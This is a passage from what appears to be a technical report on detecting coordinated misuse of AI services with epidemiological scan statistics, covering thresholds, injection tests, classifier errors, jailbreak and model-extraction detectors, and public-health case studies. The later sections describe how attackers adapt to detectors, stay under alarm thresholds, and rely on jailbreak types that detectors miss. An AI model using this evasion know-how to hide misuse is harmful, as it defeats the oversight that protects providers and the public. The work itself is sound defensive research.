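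The fifth step matters because a threshold always fits the days used to set it. Neill measured false alarms and set thresholds on the same days, which is reasonable for comparing 12 methods but cannot show whether a threshold will work on later days. A provider could set aside the most recent 90 days for testing, on which a correct threshold should raise about three alarms. If alarms are independent, a correct threshold would raise seven or more only 3% of the time, so seven would be good evidence that the threshold is too low. But the check is weak, because even if the true alarm rate were twice the intended one, seven or more alarms would occur only 39% of the time. The team should therefore keep counting alarms after the scan goes live.

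### How few days decide a strict threshold

Neill's record of emergency visits had 281 usable days. If the threshold is set to give one alarm a month, only about nine of those days exceed it, and its value depends almost entirely on those few high scores.

Suppose a provider has 281 independent days and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that nine days exceed it. The 95% interval for the true alarm rate is 1.7% to 6.0% of days, or between one alarm every 58 days and one every 17. If the days are not independent and alarms come in runs, the interval is wider, because nine high days in three runs provide little more information than three separate high days.

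The provider has too little data to set a threshold for one alarm a year. The best it can do is use the highest score on record, and the true rate could then be anything from one alarm every 77 days to one every 30 years. Fitting a Gumbel curve to the daily top scores would give an answer that looks more precise, but the tests that supported the curve used simulated data with a correct null model. Nobody knows whether the curve fits the top scores in an AI provider's log, where the highest scores may come from product launches.

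Pooling the records of several scans would provide more days of data, but it works only if their scores are similarly distributed. Across Neill's four datasets, the threshold required for the same alarm rate ranged from 7.3 to 25.0. A provider with a short history would do better to accept more frequent alarms at first and raise the threshold as its record grows.

### When the past contains misuse

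The replay treats every past alarm as false. If some of the high scores came from real campaigns, the threshold will be too high.

Suppose an unnoticed campaign caused six of the nine highest days. Ordinary traffic then exceeds the threshold on only 3 of the other 275 days, or about once every three months. The team will get fewer false alarms than it can handle, and a slightly smaller version of the same campaign could return without raising an alarm.

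Because the threshold depends on so few days, staff can investigate each of them. They should remove a day only if they find misuse on it. They should keep days when a launch or a holiday caused the high score, since similar days will come again. Removing days just because they look odd can set the threshold too low. If those six days were harmless and staff removed them, the new threshold would be the old sixteenth-highest score, and ordinary traffic would raise an alarm about every 19 days.

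Some misuse will stay in the record whatever the team does. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among the WildChat prompts they had meant to use as harmless, or about one in every 365 prompts. They ran each prompt through a small model and checked by hand the 1,200 that produced toxic answers. This check would have missed any jailbreak that failed on the small model.

### Testing with artificial clusters

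The replay measures false alarms. To measure detection, the provider needs campaigns of known size and timing. It can create them by adding artificial requests to real traffic, a method epidemiologists call injection.

In Neill's version, each outbreak lasted a week and grew steadily. For a medium-sized outbreak in cough and cold medicine, the simulator added about 100 sales on the first day, 200 on the second and 700 on the seventh. The outbreak covered a postal code and its nearest neighbours, while the scan searched rectangles, so the outbreak's exact area was rarely one of the windows searched. A provider should likewise inject clusters that don't exactly match the nodes of its topic tree, because matching clusters would make the scan look better than it is.

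Neill chose outbreak sizes that most methods would eventually detect, and Kulldorff's score detected between 85% and 99.5% of the small outbreaks. Detection rates were much lower in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017), which used smaller outbreaks. The team, at New York City's health department, added 120 artificial outbreaks to two years of real emergency visits for breathing problems. With each method set to raise no alarm on 95% of ordinary days, Kulldorff's spatial scan detected 3% of the outbreaks, a Bayesian regression detected 2%, and the space-time permutation scan detected none.

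The size of the outbreaks explains most of this. A postal code averaged four such visits a day, and a typical outbreak added two a day in each of about three codes. Three average codes would have 18 visits instead of 12, which gives a score of only 1.3. A detection rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the size of the injected clusters.

A provider can inject flags directly into the counts, which tests only the scan. It can also inject whole requests and run the classifier on them, which tests the scan and classifier together and shows which kinds of request the classifier misses. Piet and colleagues' material would suit the second test, because they paired jailbreak prompts with more than 3,900 different harmful questions so that a detector could not just memorise the wording. The tester should spread the requests over invented accounts in various ways, since a scan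 that counts accounts will respond differently to one heavy user than to fifty light ones.

The results should include at least three measures:

- **Share found.** This is the proportion of injected clusters that raise an alarm, given separately for each size.
- **Delay.** This is the number of days from the first injected request to the first alarm.
- **Match.** This has two parts: how much of the injected cluster lies inside the reported window, and how much of the window belongs to the cluster.

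A scan can find the whole cluster and still report a window that matches it poorly. Suppose the tester injects requests into two topics for three days, and the scan reports a branch of eight topics over seven days. The window contains the whole cluster, but only 6 of its 56 topic-days, or 11%, contain injected requests, so investigators would have to read a lot of ordinary traffic. Mathes and colleagues counted an alarm as a success if it included at least one affected postal code on one affected day, so their measure doesn't penalize windows that are too large.

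Their definition also counts some chance alarms as detections. In a separate test of citywide counts, the best method detected 45% of the small outbreaks that lasted between 15 and 32 days. But a method that raised alarms at random on 5% of days would raise at least one during a 15-day outbreak 54% of the time. The tester can avoid this problem by running the scan with and without the injected requests and counting only the alarms that the requests cause.

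The share of alarms that are correct is the least useful result of an injection test, because it depends on how often testers inject outbreaks, whereas a provider wants to know how often real campaigns occur. Mathes and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the spatial methods' alarms were correct, partly because they had to count alarms for real outbreaks in the data as false. Also, each test dataset covered 730 days but held only one artificial outbreak. A 5% alarm rate would produce about 36 false alarms in each, so even a method that detected every outbreak would have had a low share of correct alarms.

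### How large a rise reaches the threshold

A simple calculation gives a lower limit on what an injection test will find. Suppose the replay gives a threshold of 10, close to the 10.6 that Neill needed for data on thermometer sales. The table uses the expectation-based score, which is almost the same as Kulldorff's when the window is a small part of the log.

| Expected flags | Flags needed for a score of 10 | Rise | Extra flags for an 80% chance of an alarm |
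|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 260% | 16 |
| 50 | 85 | 70% | 43 |
| 500 | 604 | 21% | 125 |
| 5,000 | 5,320 | 6.4% | 380 |

The last column is larger than the gap between the first two because ordinary counts vary. If a campaign adds 104 flags to a topic with an expected count of 500, the total will reach 604 only about half the time, because the topic's other flags may number fewer than 500 that week.

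For large counts, the number of extra flags needed is about 4.5 times the square root of the expected count. Multiplying the expected count by 100 therefore multiplies the extra flags needed by only about 10, so the smallest detectable percentage rise is about a tenth as large. In a small window, a campaign has to more than triple the count to be detected, but that may take only 13 flags.

Overdispersion raises these numbers. If counts have four times the Poisson variance, the scores of ordinary traffic are about four times as high, and so is the threshold from the replay. With a threshold of 40, the topic with 500 expected flags needs 213 extra flags to reach it, instead of 104.

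### What classifier errors do to a rise

The table counts flags, but a provider wants to detect misuse, and most flags may be wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 request in 10,000 is misuse, and that the classifier catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it then flags an average of 0.9 correctly and 50 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

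If misuse triples, the correct flags rise from 0.9 to 2.7, but the total rises only from 50.9 to 52.7, or 3.5%. As a rule of thumb, when misuse is rare and grows to k times its usual level, flags rise by

(k − 1) × the share of flags that are correct

which here is 2 × 1.8%. A rise of 3.5% reaches a score of 10 only when the expected count is about 16,000, which takes 3.2 million requests.

A larger log does not solve the problem, because the effect of drift on the score grows with the log. At an expected count of 16,000, a harmless drift of 5% adds 20 to the score. The replay would set the threshold above that level, so the tripling could not be distinguished from ordinary variation. The Bing Copilot data showed that drift of this size is realistic.

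A more precise classifier helps much more. The next table varies only the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags.

| Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Rise in flags when misuse triples | Expected flags needed | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 16,000 | 3.2 million |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 16.5% | 770 | 710,000 |
| 0.01% | 47% | 95% | 29 | 150,000 |
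| None | 100% | 200% | 8 | 86,000 |

A provider can reach the lower rows of this table without replacing its classifier. The 3.2 million requests in the first row produce only about 16,000 flags, so a stronger model can review them all. If that model removes 98% of the false flags and keeps the correct ones, the third row applies.

The scan can also use a stricter rule than the one that blocks requests. A provider may block doubtful requests to be safe, as Anthropic does for Fable 5, but count only those with a high classifier score. This loses some real misuse, which is often worth it. When nearly all flags are wrong, the number of requests needed to detect a given rise is proportional to

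(share of harmless requests flagged) / (share of misuse caught)²

so cutting wrong flags to a quarter makes up for catching only half as much misuse.

Narrow windows reduce the dilution too. With the first classifier, if all the extra misuse falls in one topic with 1% of the traffic, that topic's flags rise to 4.5 times their usual number. The scan can detect this rise when 14 flags appear where three are expected, which takes about 60,000 requests in the whole log instead of 3.2 million. This is the best argument for scanning many topics instead of charting the total, but it depends on the campaign staying within a topic on the list.

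The result also depends on how common misuse is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of requests are malicious, based on public chat data. At that rate, 94% of the first classifier's flags would be correct, and an expected count of nine would be enough to detect a tripling. The share for a large provider is probably much lower overall, though it could be high in a few topics.

### Error rates of real classifiers

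*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When run on live traffic without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of requests. An earlier system flagged 0.38%. These rates include correct flags, so the share of harmless requests flagged can be no higher. If 1 request in 10,000 were misuse and both systems caught 90% of it, detecting a tripling would take about 2.4 million requests with the earlier system and 340,000 with the newer one. Misuse in this field could be far rarer, which would make both numbers much larger.

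In a related design by Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier. A provider with such a system should scan the second stage's flags, because at most one in a thousand of the first stage's flags would be correct at the misuse rate above.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use the internal signals of small open models. They set each detector to flag 5% of a collection of carefully written harmless instructions, then ran it on 500 harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model. A provider that estimates its error rate from a test set like the first could therefore expect far fewer false flags than it will get.

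When the detectors were reset on real users' prompts to allow a false positive rate of only 1%, none caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average across 12 kinds. The best result came from a simple classifier trained on the internal signals of Llama 3. At this strict setting it flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, though that rate is based on only two flagged prompts out of 500. At a looser setting it caught 68.3% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. The strict setting is better for a scan even though it misses more jailbreaks, because with misuse at 1 in 10,000, a scan would need about 12 million requests to detect a tripling at the strict setting and 32 million at the loose one.

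An average detection rate can also hide a type of attack that the classifier almost always misses. On Llama 3, MTK caught 96% of one kind of jailbreak but only 0.2% of another, called SAA, so a campaign that relied on SAA would produce almost no flags. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of SAA attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all SAA attacks when it flagged 7.6%. A small adjustment to the classifier could therefore multiply the flags from an unchanged campaign by about nine. Tehabsim and colleagues used published attacks that were not designed to evade these detectors, so a determined attacker might escape detection more often.

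Published summaries often leave out the numbers needed for a scan. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it would score a random attack above a random harmless case 87.9% of the time. But only 7.6% of its alerts were correct when 2% of cases were attacks, and only 0.4% were correct when 0.1% of cases were attacks. At the lower rate, tripling the attacks would raise the number of alerts by less than 1%. The detector also flagged some kinds of harmless cases more often than others, so a change in the mix of harmless traffic would change the alert count even without any attacks.

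A provider will find it hard to measure how much misuse its classifier misses. In the invented example, missed misuse makes up 1 in 100,000 requests, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests to find one case. Injecting test requests gives a quicker estimate, but only for the kinds of misuse the tester thought of.

### Public data for a trial

Researchers outside the companies could try the whole procedure on public chat logs. The most suitable dataset is *WildChat 4.8M Full* (2025), which has 4,743,336 conversations up to the end of July 2025. It includes timestamps, countries, hashed IP addresses, the full text, and the results of two automatic moderation tools. Researchers have to apply for access. The freely available version is unsuitable because its makers removed every conversation the moderation tools flagged.

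The later data contains huge spikes in daily conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* traced them to large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, and kept only the data from before September 2024, which covers about 17 months. A researcher could use the first three months for baselines, the next nine to set a threshold, and the last five to check it. If the threshold is set to give one alarm a month, the nine months of scores will contain about nine exceedances, the same number as in Neill's emergency-visit data. The spikes would also make a good test, since a scan of flagged requests should not raise an alarm if the templated prompts are harmless.

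WildChat's users also differ from most people who use AI. Ai2, the institute that hosts the project's website, warns that they are mostly developers or people connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged toxic conversations, so a threshold from WildChat would not transfer to a company's own log. The data could still be used to test whether simulated thresholds fail on chat traffic as badly as they did on medicine sales.

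Two other collections contain conversations that people chose to publish. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 142,808 conversations from five platforms, dated between April 2023 and October 2025. *sharetrawl* (2026) extends this to 244,484 conversations from nine platforms and adds new ones every week. It includes harm labels, but its list of fields has no user identifier, so a scan could not group conversations by account.

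Its counts over time are also hard to interpret. Some dates record when the collectors found a conversation, not when it took place, so a busy week of collecting could look like a cluster. People tend to share what is funny or outrageous, and the mix of platforms depends on which links the collectors can find. The counts also depend on the classifier. Detoxify flags 1.7% of the messages and Llama Guard 3 flags 4.8% of them, so a researcher should run the trial with both and see whether the same windows stand out.

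None of these collections lists known campaigns, so a trial would have to inject its own. JailbreaksOverTime could supply the jailbreak prompts but not the background traffic, because most of its jailbreaks arrive at a fixed daily rate, without the natural rises and falls that a threshold has to allow for.

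## Have scans found real clusters, and what has been tried on AI traffic?

Health departments have run Kulldorff's scan on live data for more than 20 years. It has found real outbreaks, sometimes before anyone else noticed them, but it has missed many known clusters and raised alarms that nobody could explain. There appears to be no published trial of the scan on AI usage logs, so the evidence for those logs comes from other kinds of detector.

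### Outbreaks found early

Kulldorff and colleagues tested their space-time permutation scan by replaying a year of New York emergency visits for diarrhoea, from November 2001 to November 2002. For each day they ran one scan by patients' home postal codes and another by hospital, and they kept signals with a recurrence interval of at least a year. The strongest signal, on 9 February 2002, covered 63 hospital visits in two days by patients from 17 postal codes in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, where 34.7 were expected. The next day, visits began to rise sharply across the city, mostly among young children, and stayed high until 20 March. Laboratory tests suggested rotavirus.

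Kulldorff and colleagues conclude that four of the five strongest signals, including one from live use in 2003, were likely local precursors of citywide outbreaks. By their own dates, though, only two of the four, the rotavirus signal and one on 2 November 2002, came just before citywide rises. An outbreak of norovirus, another stomach infection, had already begun shortly before the signal of 21 November 2001, and the 2003 signal came 12 days into a gradual rise in flu.

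The city later extended daily scanning to laboratory reports of 35 diseases. *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2016) describes the results from February 2014 to September 2015. On Friday 17 July 2015, the scan found a cluster of eight cases of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, centred in the South Bronx. Staff who reviewed individual cases noticed an increase after the weekend, on Monday, and a nurse in the area phoned to report one on Tuesday. The source was a cooling tower, and the outbreak became the second largest of its kind in US history.

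The scan made more difference with shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut. An outbreak began in Brooklyn in late October 2014, and the scan found it on 14 November, when there were nine cases. The health department doesn't routinely investigate individual reports of shigellosis, so the scan alone prompted the early response. Staff visited schools and daycare centres to promote handwashing, and the outbreak subsided by mid-March. An AI provider that flags too many requests for staff to read each one is in a similar position.

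The tree-temporal scan also flagged the coronavirus variant EG.5.1 early, on 22 June 2023, based on 11 cases. The World Health Organization named EG.5 a variant of interest seven weeks later. However, Greene and colleagues chose this case as an illustration and did not assess every coronavirus signal. The same scan flagged five other variants, three of which each made up less than 1% of the cases sequenced in the latest week.

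### How many alarms were real

In the 2005 study, eight signals passed a threshold set to allow each daily scan one false alarm a year. Six of them came just before or during a citywide outbreak. The other two may have been false. One was a group of ten patients at a single hospital in Queens, where 2.3 were expected, and it matched no known outbreak. Two false alarms is about what chance should produce, because two scans ran each day. But counting every signal during a citywide outbreak as correct is generous, since one of those outbreaks lasted nearly six weeks.

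The daily programme ran 38 scans, some limited to young children. At its threshold of 100 days, it produced 28 distinct signals a year across 15 diseases, which staff considered a reasonable number to investigate. The table compares the signals at three thresholds with the number of alarms expected by chance alone.

| Threshold | Chance alarms expected a year | Distinct signals a year | Distinct signals for Legionnaires' disease |
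|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 462 | 69.8 | 11.4 |
| 100 days | 139 | 27.6 | 9.1 |
| 365 days | 38 | 17.8 | 9.1 |

The scans produced fewer signals than expected for at least two reasons. The expected numbers count every day of an alarm separately, while an alarm lasting many days can be a single signal. Also, 12 of the 35 diseases had fewer than 20 cases a year, and a scan of so few cases rarely produces a low p-value.

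Raising the threshold from 30 days to 365 should remove about 92% of chance alarms. It removed 75% of all signals, but only 20% of those for Legionnaires' disease. So most of the Legionnaires' signals were probably not due to chance, although a null model that fits the disease badly would produce the same pattern. Greene and colleagues describe several confirmed outbreaks but don't say how many of the 28 signals were real.

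Even a real cluster may need no response. One signal had a recurrence interval of 1,000 days, the highest possible with 999 simulations. It came from six members of one household who had caught giardiasis, an intestinal infection, on a trip abroad. A comparable cluster in AI logs would be a batch of flagged requests from one account.

The *Salmonella* scans have a fuller accounting. In a year of weekly scans, Greene and colleagues found 15 credible clusters, after setting aside the two caused by duplicate samples:

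- Two were typhoid or paratyphoid infections caught while travelling.
- Two were families who had shared a meal or some other exposure.
- Two were part of larger outbreaks in several states.
- Two came from strains that had been causing illness for a long time.
- Seven remained unsolved, meaning that investigators found no common source.

The investigators had a good chance of finding a source, because 80% of the patients with usable genetic data had given at least a partial interview. A weekly scan with a recurrence interval threshold of 100 days should raise three or four false alarms a year, so some of the unsolved clusters may have occurred by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for two of them, which had recurrence intervals above 30 years, though each contained only two patients.

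For 12 of the 15 clusters, Greene and colleagues report whether the city's laboratory also found them by its usual methods. It found nine at about the same time. Two others consisted of patients whose samples had gone to other laboratories, and the city's laboratory missed the last one because of a technical fault.

### Outbreaks the scans missed

During the year of the diarrhoea trial, several institutions reported stomach outbreaks that the scan missed. In one outbreak, the sick schoolchildren went to a hospital that didn't send data to the city. In others, the patients never went to an emergency department.

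The worst result comes from *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* (Edens, Alden and colleagues, 2019), which simulated daily scans for 2012 to 2015 in ten areas of the United States. The scans used patients' home addresses, circles of up to 6 km and periods of up to 90 days. They produced 39 distinct signals at the 5% level, but none matched any of the 36 clusters that health departments had investigated in those years.

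The scan could not have found 19 of the 36 clusters it missed. Fourteen involved travel, typically to the same hotel, which the patients' home addresses didn't show. The other five lasted longer than 90 days. In a usage log, the equivalent is a campaign whose accounts share only something the provider doesn't record, or one that lasts longer than the scan's longest window. The scan missed the remaining 17 probably because many were tiny, as the median cluster had two patients.

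Chance could easily explain the 39 signals. At the 5% level, a daily scan should raise about 73 alarms per area by chance over four years, or 730 in all, although many would belong to the same runs. Seven signals remained at the 1% level, and they matched no known cluster either.

Edens and colleagues also ran one retrospective scan of the full five years in each state, which found nothing significant. They take this as further evidence that the 39 signals were false. This evidence is weak because the retrospective scan has to correct for every window in five years of data, so a cluster that barely passes a daily threshold usually won't be significant. The retrospective scan also missed all the known clusters. Edens and colleagues could not investigate the signals and acknowledge that they can't be certain the signals were false.

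They suggest that the scan works best in a dense city with many cases, where staff struggle to see which ones are related. This would fit the good results in New York. Elsewhere, two patients from the same hotel are enough to start an investigation, so the scan adds little.

### How much one success depends on the settings

*Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan*, published in October 2026, reports a success despite few cases. Outside prisons, California recorded only about ten new cases of this liver infection a month in 2022 and 2023. The one confirmed community outbreak was at a pain clinic in Los Angeles, where investigators suspected a contaminated vial of medicine.

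The researchers reconstructed the scan that the state could have run on 28 August 2022, one day after the date assigned to the clinic's second case. It found three patients in a circle with a radius of about 19 km, where 0.11 were expected, and the recurrence interval was 1.7 years. Two of the three had been to the clinic. The one-day delay is optimistic, because the researchers dated cases by when symptoms began, and reports arrive later than that.

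Either of two changes in settings would have put the signal's recurrence interval below the state's planned threshold of 100 days. Limiting clusters to a radius of 10 km cut the interval to 32 days, and switching from weekly to daily data and scans cut it to 77 days. The researchers attribute the second drop to the small number of cases per day.

Most of the second change, though, comes from scanning daily instead of weekly. A recurrence interval of 1.7 years from a weekly scan corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, and 77 days from a daily scan corresponds to 0.013, so the evidence for the cluster was nearly the same. A daily scan has seven times as many chances to produce a p-value that low, so a provider that switches from weekly to daily scans will also see its recurrence intervals shrink.

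The researchers already knew about the outbreak when they chose the settings. They first grouped patients by census tract and found no significant clusters, though they did not simply pick whichever settings gave the strongest signal. With only one outbreak to find, they could not estimate how many others the scan would catch, as they acknowledge.

### No published trial on AI usage logs

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial of a scan statistic, Kulldorff's or a variant, on AI usage logs. The closest studies either apply scans to other data, as *Semantic Scan* does, or search AI logs without a scan, as Tamkin and colleagues do with Clio.

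*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) applies a scan to a language model's internal signals. It compares the signals for each sentence with those for a reference set of normal sentences and gives each signal a p-value. It then searches for the combination of sentences and internal nodes with the most surprising p-values. Such a scan could reveal that a model processes false statements differently from true ones, but it doesn't use information about who sent a request or when.

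### Comparing a window of queries with ordinary traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) presents the detector most relevant to coordinated misuse. Model extraction means querying a model many times to copy its abilities, as in the distillation campaigns Anthropic disclosed. The detector tests whether the mix of topics and wording in a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, differs from that of ordinary traffic. It does not need a classifier to flag the queries.

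The detector converts each query into an embedding, then measures the similarity of any two queries on a scale that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. From these similarities it calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within ordinary traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the window is ordinary, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.50 to each other. A window made up entirely of attack queries might have 0.60 within itself and 0.45 with ordinary traffic, so MMD² would be 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.90 = 0.20. (These numbers are invented.)

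Mixing in harmless queries weakens the signal quickly. If attackers send a share ρ of the window, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a pure attack. At 10% it is a hundredth of that value, and at 5% a four-hundredth, or 0.0005 in the example. Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairs of attack and normal queries, with these average results:

| Share of queries from attackers | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
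| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Larger windows help because random variation in MMD² shrinks as the window grows. In a test on five of the pairs, the detector caught a 5% share in 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows. By the formula, catching a 2.5% share equally often would take a window roughly four times as large.

### Calibrating on harmless traffic alone

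Liu and colleagues set the threshold without using examples of attacks. They put 80% of the normal queries in a reference pool, drew 1,000 pairs of random batches from it, and calculated MMD² for each pair. They set the threshold at the value that 5% of these comparisons exceeded. They used the other 20% of the normal queries to measure false positives.

This resembles Monte Carlo calibration, except that the comparison data are real queries instead of simulated counts. It should give a false-positive rate of about 5%, so 0.3% is surprisingly low. This is probably because the detector averages its comparisons of each incoming window with 20 reference batches, which makes its score steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used only one reference batch, the rate was 5.3%. Calibrating with the same averaging should allow a lower threshold, which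 would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

A service with a million queries a day has about 667 windows of 1,500 queries, so the 0.3% false-positive rate would mean about two false alarms a day. One rival method, based on how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, caught 70.5% of windows where attacks made up 5% of queries, but its 14.2% false-positive rate would mean about 95 false alarms a day.

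Real traffic would probably produce more false alarms than the test did. The harmless windows were random samples from the same collection as the reference batches, so they contained no drift and no bursts from one user. Most of the collections were research datasets, such as film reviews or reading-comprehension questions, which are far more uniform than a provider's traffic. Only the medical queries came from real chatbot users, through the WildChat dataset. Liu and colleagues warn that ordinary traffic may drift and recommend recalibrating regularly on recent harmless queries.

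### When attacks get into the reference data

A provider can't be sure its past traffic is harmless, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with attack queries mixed into the reference pool. The table arranges their results by the gap between the share of attack queries in the reference pool and the share in the window.

| Attack share in reference pool | Attack share in window | Gap | Windows flagged |
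|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 0% | 5% | 5 points | 59.7% |
| 5% | 0% | 5 points | 62.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 57.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 62.6% |
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 90.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 93.9% |

The detector responds to the size of the gap, not its direction, as the formula predicts. If an unnoticed campaign supplies 5% of a provider's traffic for months and the provider uses those months as its reference, the detector will almost never flag the campaign. If the campaign then stops, the detector will flag most of the harmless windows that follow.

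Light contamination does less damage. With 1% of attack queries in the reference pool, false positives stayed at 1.1%. The detector still caught 88.6% of windows in which attacks made up 10% of queries, but only 31.0% of those in which they made up 5%, about half as many as before. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a trusted set of queries and controlling what is added later.

A scan that looks only for excesses is less fragile in one respect, because with the expectation-based score, a topic that returns to its normal level after past misuse scores zero. The past misuse still raises the scan's expected counts, which may hide the next campaign.

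### Finding scripted prompts

*LPDetective* (Luo, Shen and Wu, 2025) uses a four-step method to look for a narrower pattern, in which programs repeatedly send the same prompt with small changes.

1. It groups messages by features of the user's device and connection.
2. Within each group, it measures how different any two messages are by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, relative to their length.
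3. It clusters messages that are nearly identical.
4. It keeps the text that the messages in a cluster share and replaces the rest with a wildcard. The result is a template that can be matched against new messages.

One template from Microsoft's Bing Copilot asked for an advertising plan for an Amazon seller, with only the product name changing.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on 118,000 Copilot messages from one day in March 2024. Of the messages it flagged, 94.6% came from bots (precision), and it flagged 93.4% of all bot messages (recall). Results were similar on samples from WildChat and another collection, ChatLog. Matching took about 0.3 seconds per 1,000 messages.

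These figures depend on how common bots are. Bots made up 28.2% of the Copilot sample, so a precision of 94.6% means the method wrongly flagged about 2.1% of human messages. If bots sent only 1% of messages, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31%. Luo and colleagues chose the settings that best balanced precision and recall, and the method doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

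The test was also easier than live use would be. Luo and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test messages could come from the same scripts, on the same day, as the messages used to build the templates. They acknowledge that the method may be slow to recognise new patterns because it learns from past conversations. For Copilot, they used Bing's existing bot-detection rules as the correct answers, so the Copilot results measure agreement with those rules.

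A scripted prompt may contain no harmful request. The most common template, with 1,319 matches, was a request for example sentences translated into modern Chinese. A provider could use the method alongside a scan by treating all messages that match one template as a single source. That would stop a translation script from raising an alarm and would link accounts that send variations of one distillation prompt.

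### What each method locates and guarantees

The three methods answer different questions, so their error rates can't be compared directly.

| Method | What an alarm identifies | What it guarantees about false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kulldorff's scan | A set of places, topics or accounts, and a period | A chosen rate per scan, covering all windows, if the null model is right |
| MMD detector | A whole window of queries | A chosen rate per window, if new harmless traffic resembles the reference |
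| LPDetective | Individual messages and their shared template | Nothing |

The MMD detector can respond to misuse that no classifier flags, which a scan of flagged requests can't do. But its alarm doesn't show which 75 of the 1,500 queries came from attackers, or which accounts sent them. A provider could use MMD as the score in a scan statistic by calculating it for many overlapping groups of accounts and periods, keeping the highest score and calibrating that maximum. Liu and colleagues did not try this, but they name monitoring by account and over time as future work.

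*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated traffic, pooling evidence across accounts improved detection, though the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

### An opponent who reacts

An AI provider has reason to keep its thresholds, window sizes and program code private, because a person running a misuse campaign may change tactics when the provider bans an account. New York's health department can publish these details for its Legionnaires' disease surveillance without making the next outbreak harder to find, because the bacteria don't respond to being monitored.

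Attackers who adapt to a detector mainly affect its detection rate. False alarms come mostly from ordinary users, who have no reason to adapt, so a threshold set on their traffic remains valid as long as their habits stay the same and no attacks get into the reference data. But a detection rate measured on last year's campaigns may be too high for attackers who have learned from them.

Liu and colleagues included a small test of this on one task. Before the attackers adapted to the detector, it caught 84% of windows with a 5% attack share. After they adapted, it caught 70% or 78%, depending on the version of the attack. It still caught every window with a share of 10% or more. Adapting also left the attackers with a worse copy of the model, with an accuracy of 67% instead of 76%. Liu and colleagues warn that more determined attackers could do better.

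A detector can therefore limit a campaign without catching it. In the earlier example of a topic with 500 expected flags and a threshold of 10, 125 extra flags give an 80% chance of an alarm. To stay unnoticed, an operator must keep well below that number, which makes the campaign smaller or slower. This limit applies only to requests that the classifier flags.

AI misuse can also resume after a provider responds to an alarm. Cleaning a contaminated cooling tower stops that source from infecting people, but an operator whose accounts are banned can return with new ones and different prompts. These changes also make test results go out of date. A replay of hospital visits from 2002 was still a reasonable guide to how a scan would perform years later, but a provider has to keep repeating its injection tests with recent attacks.
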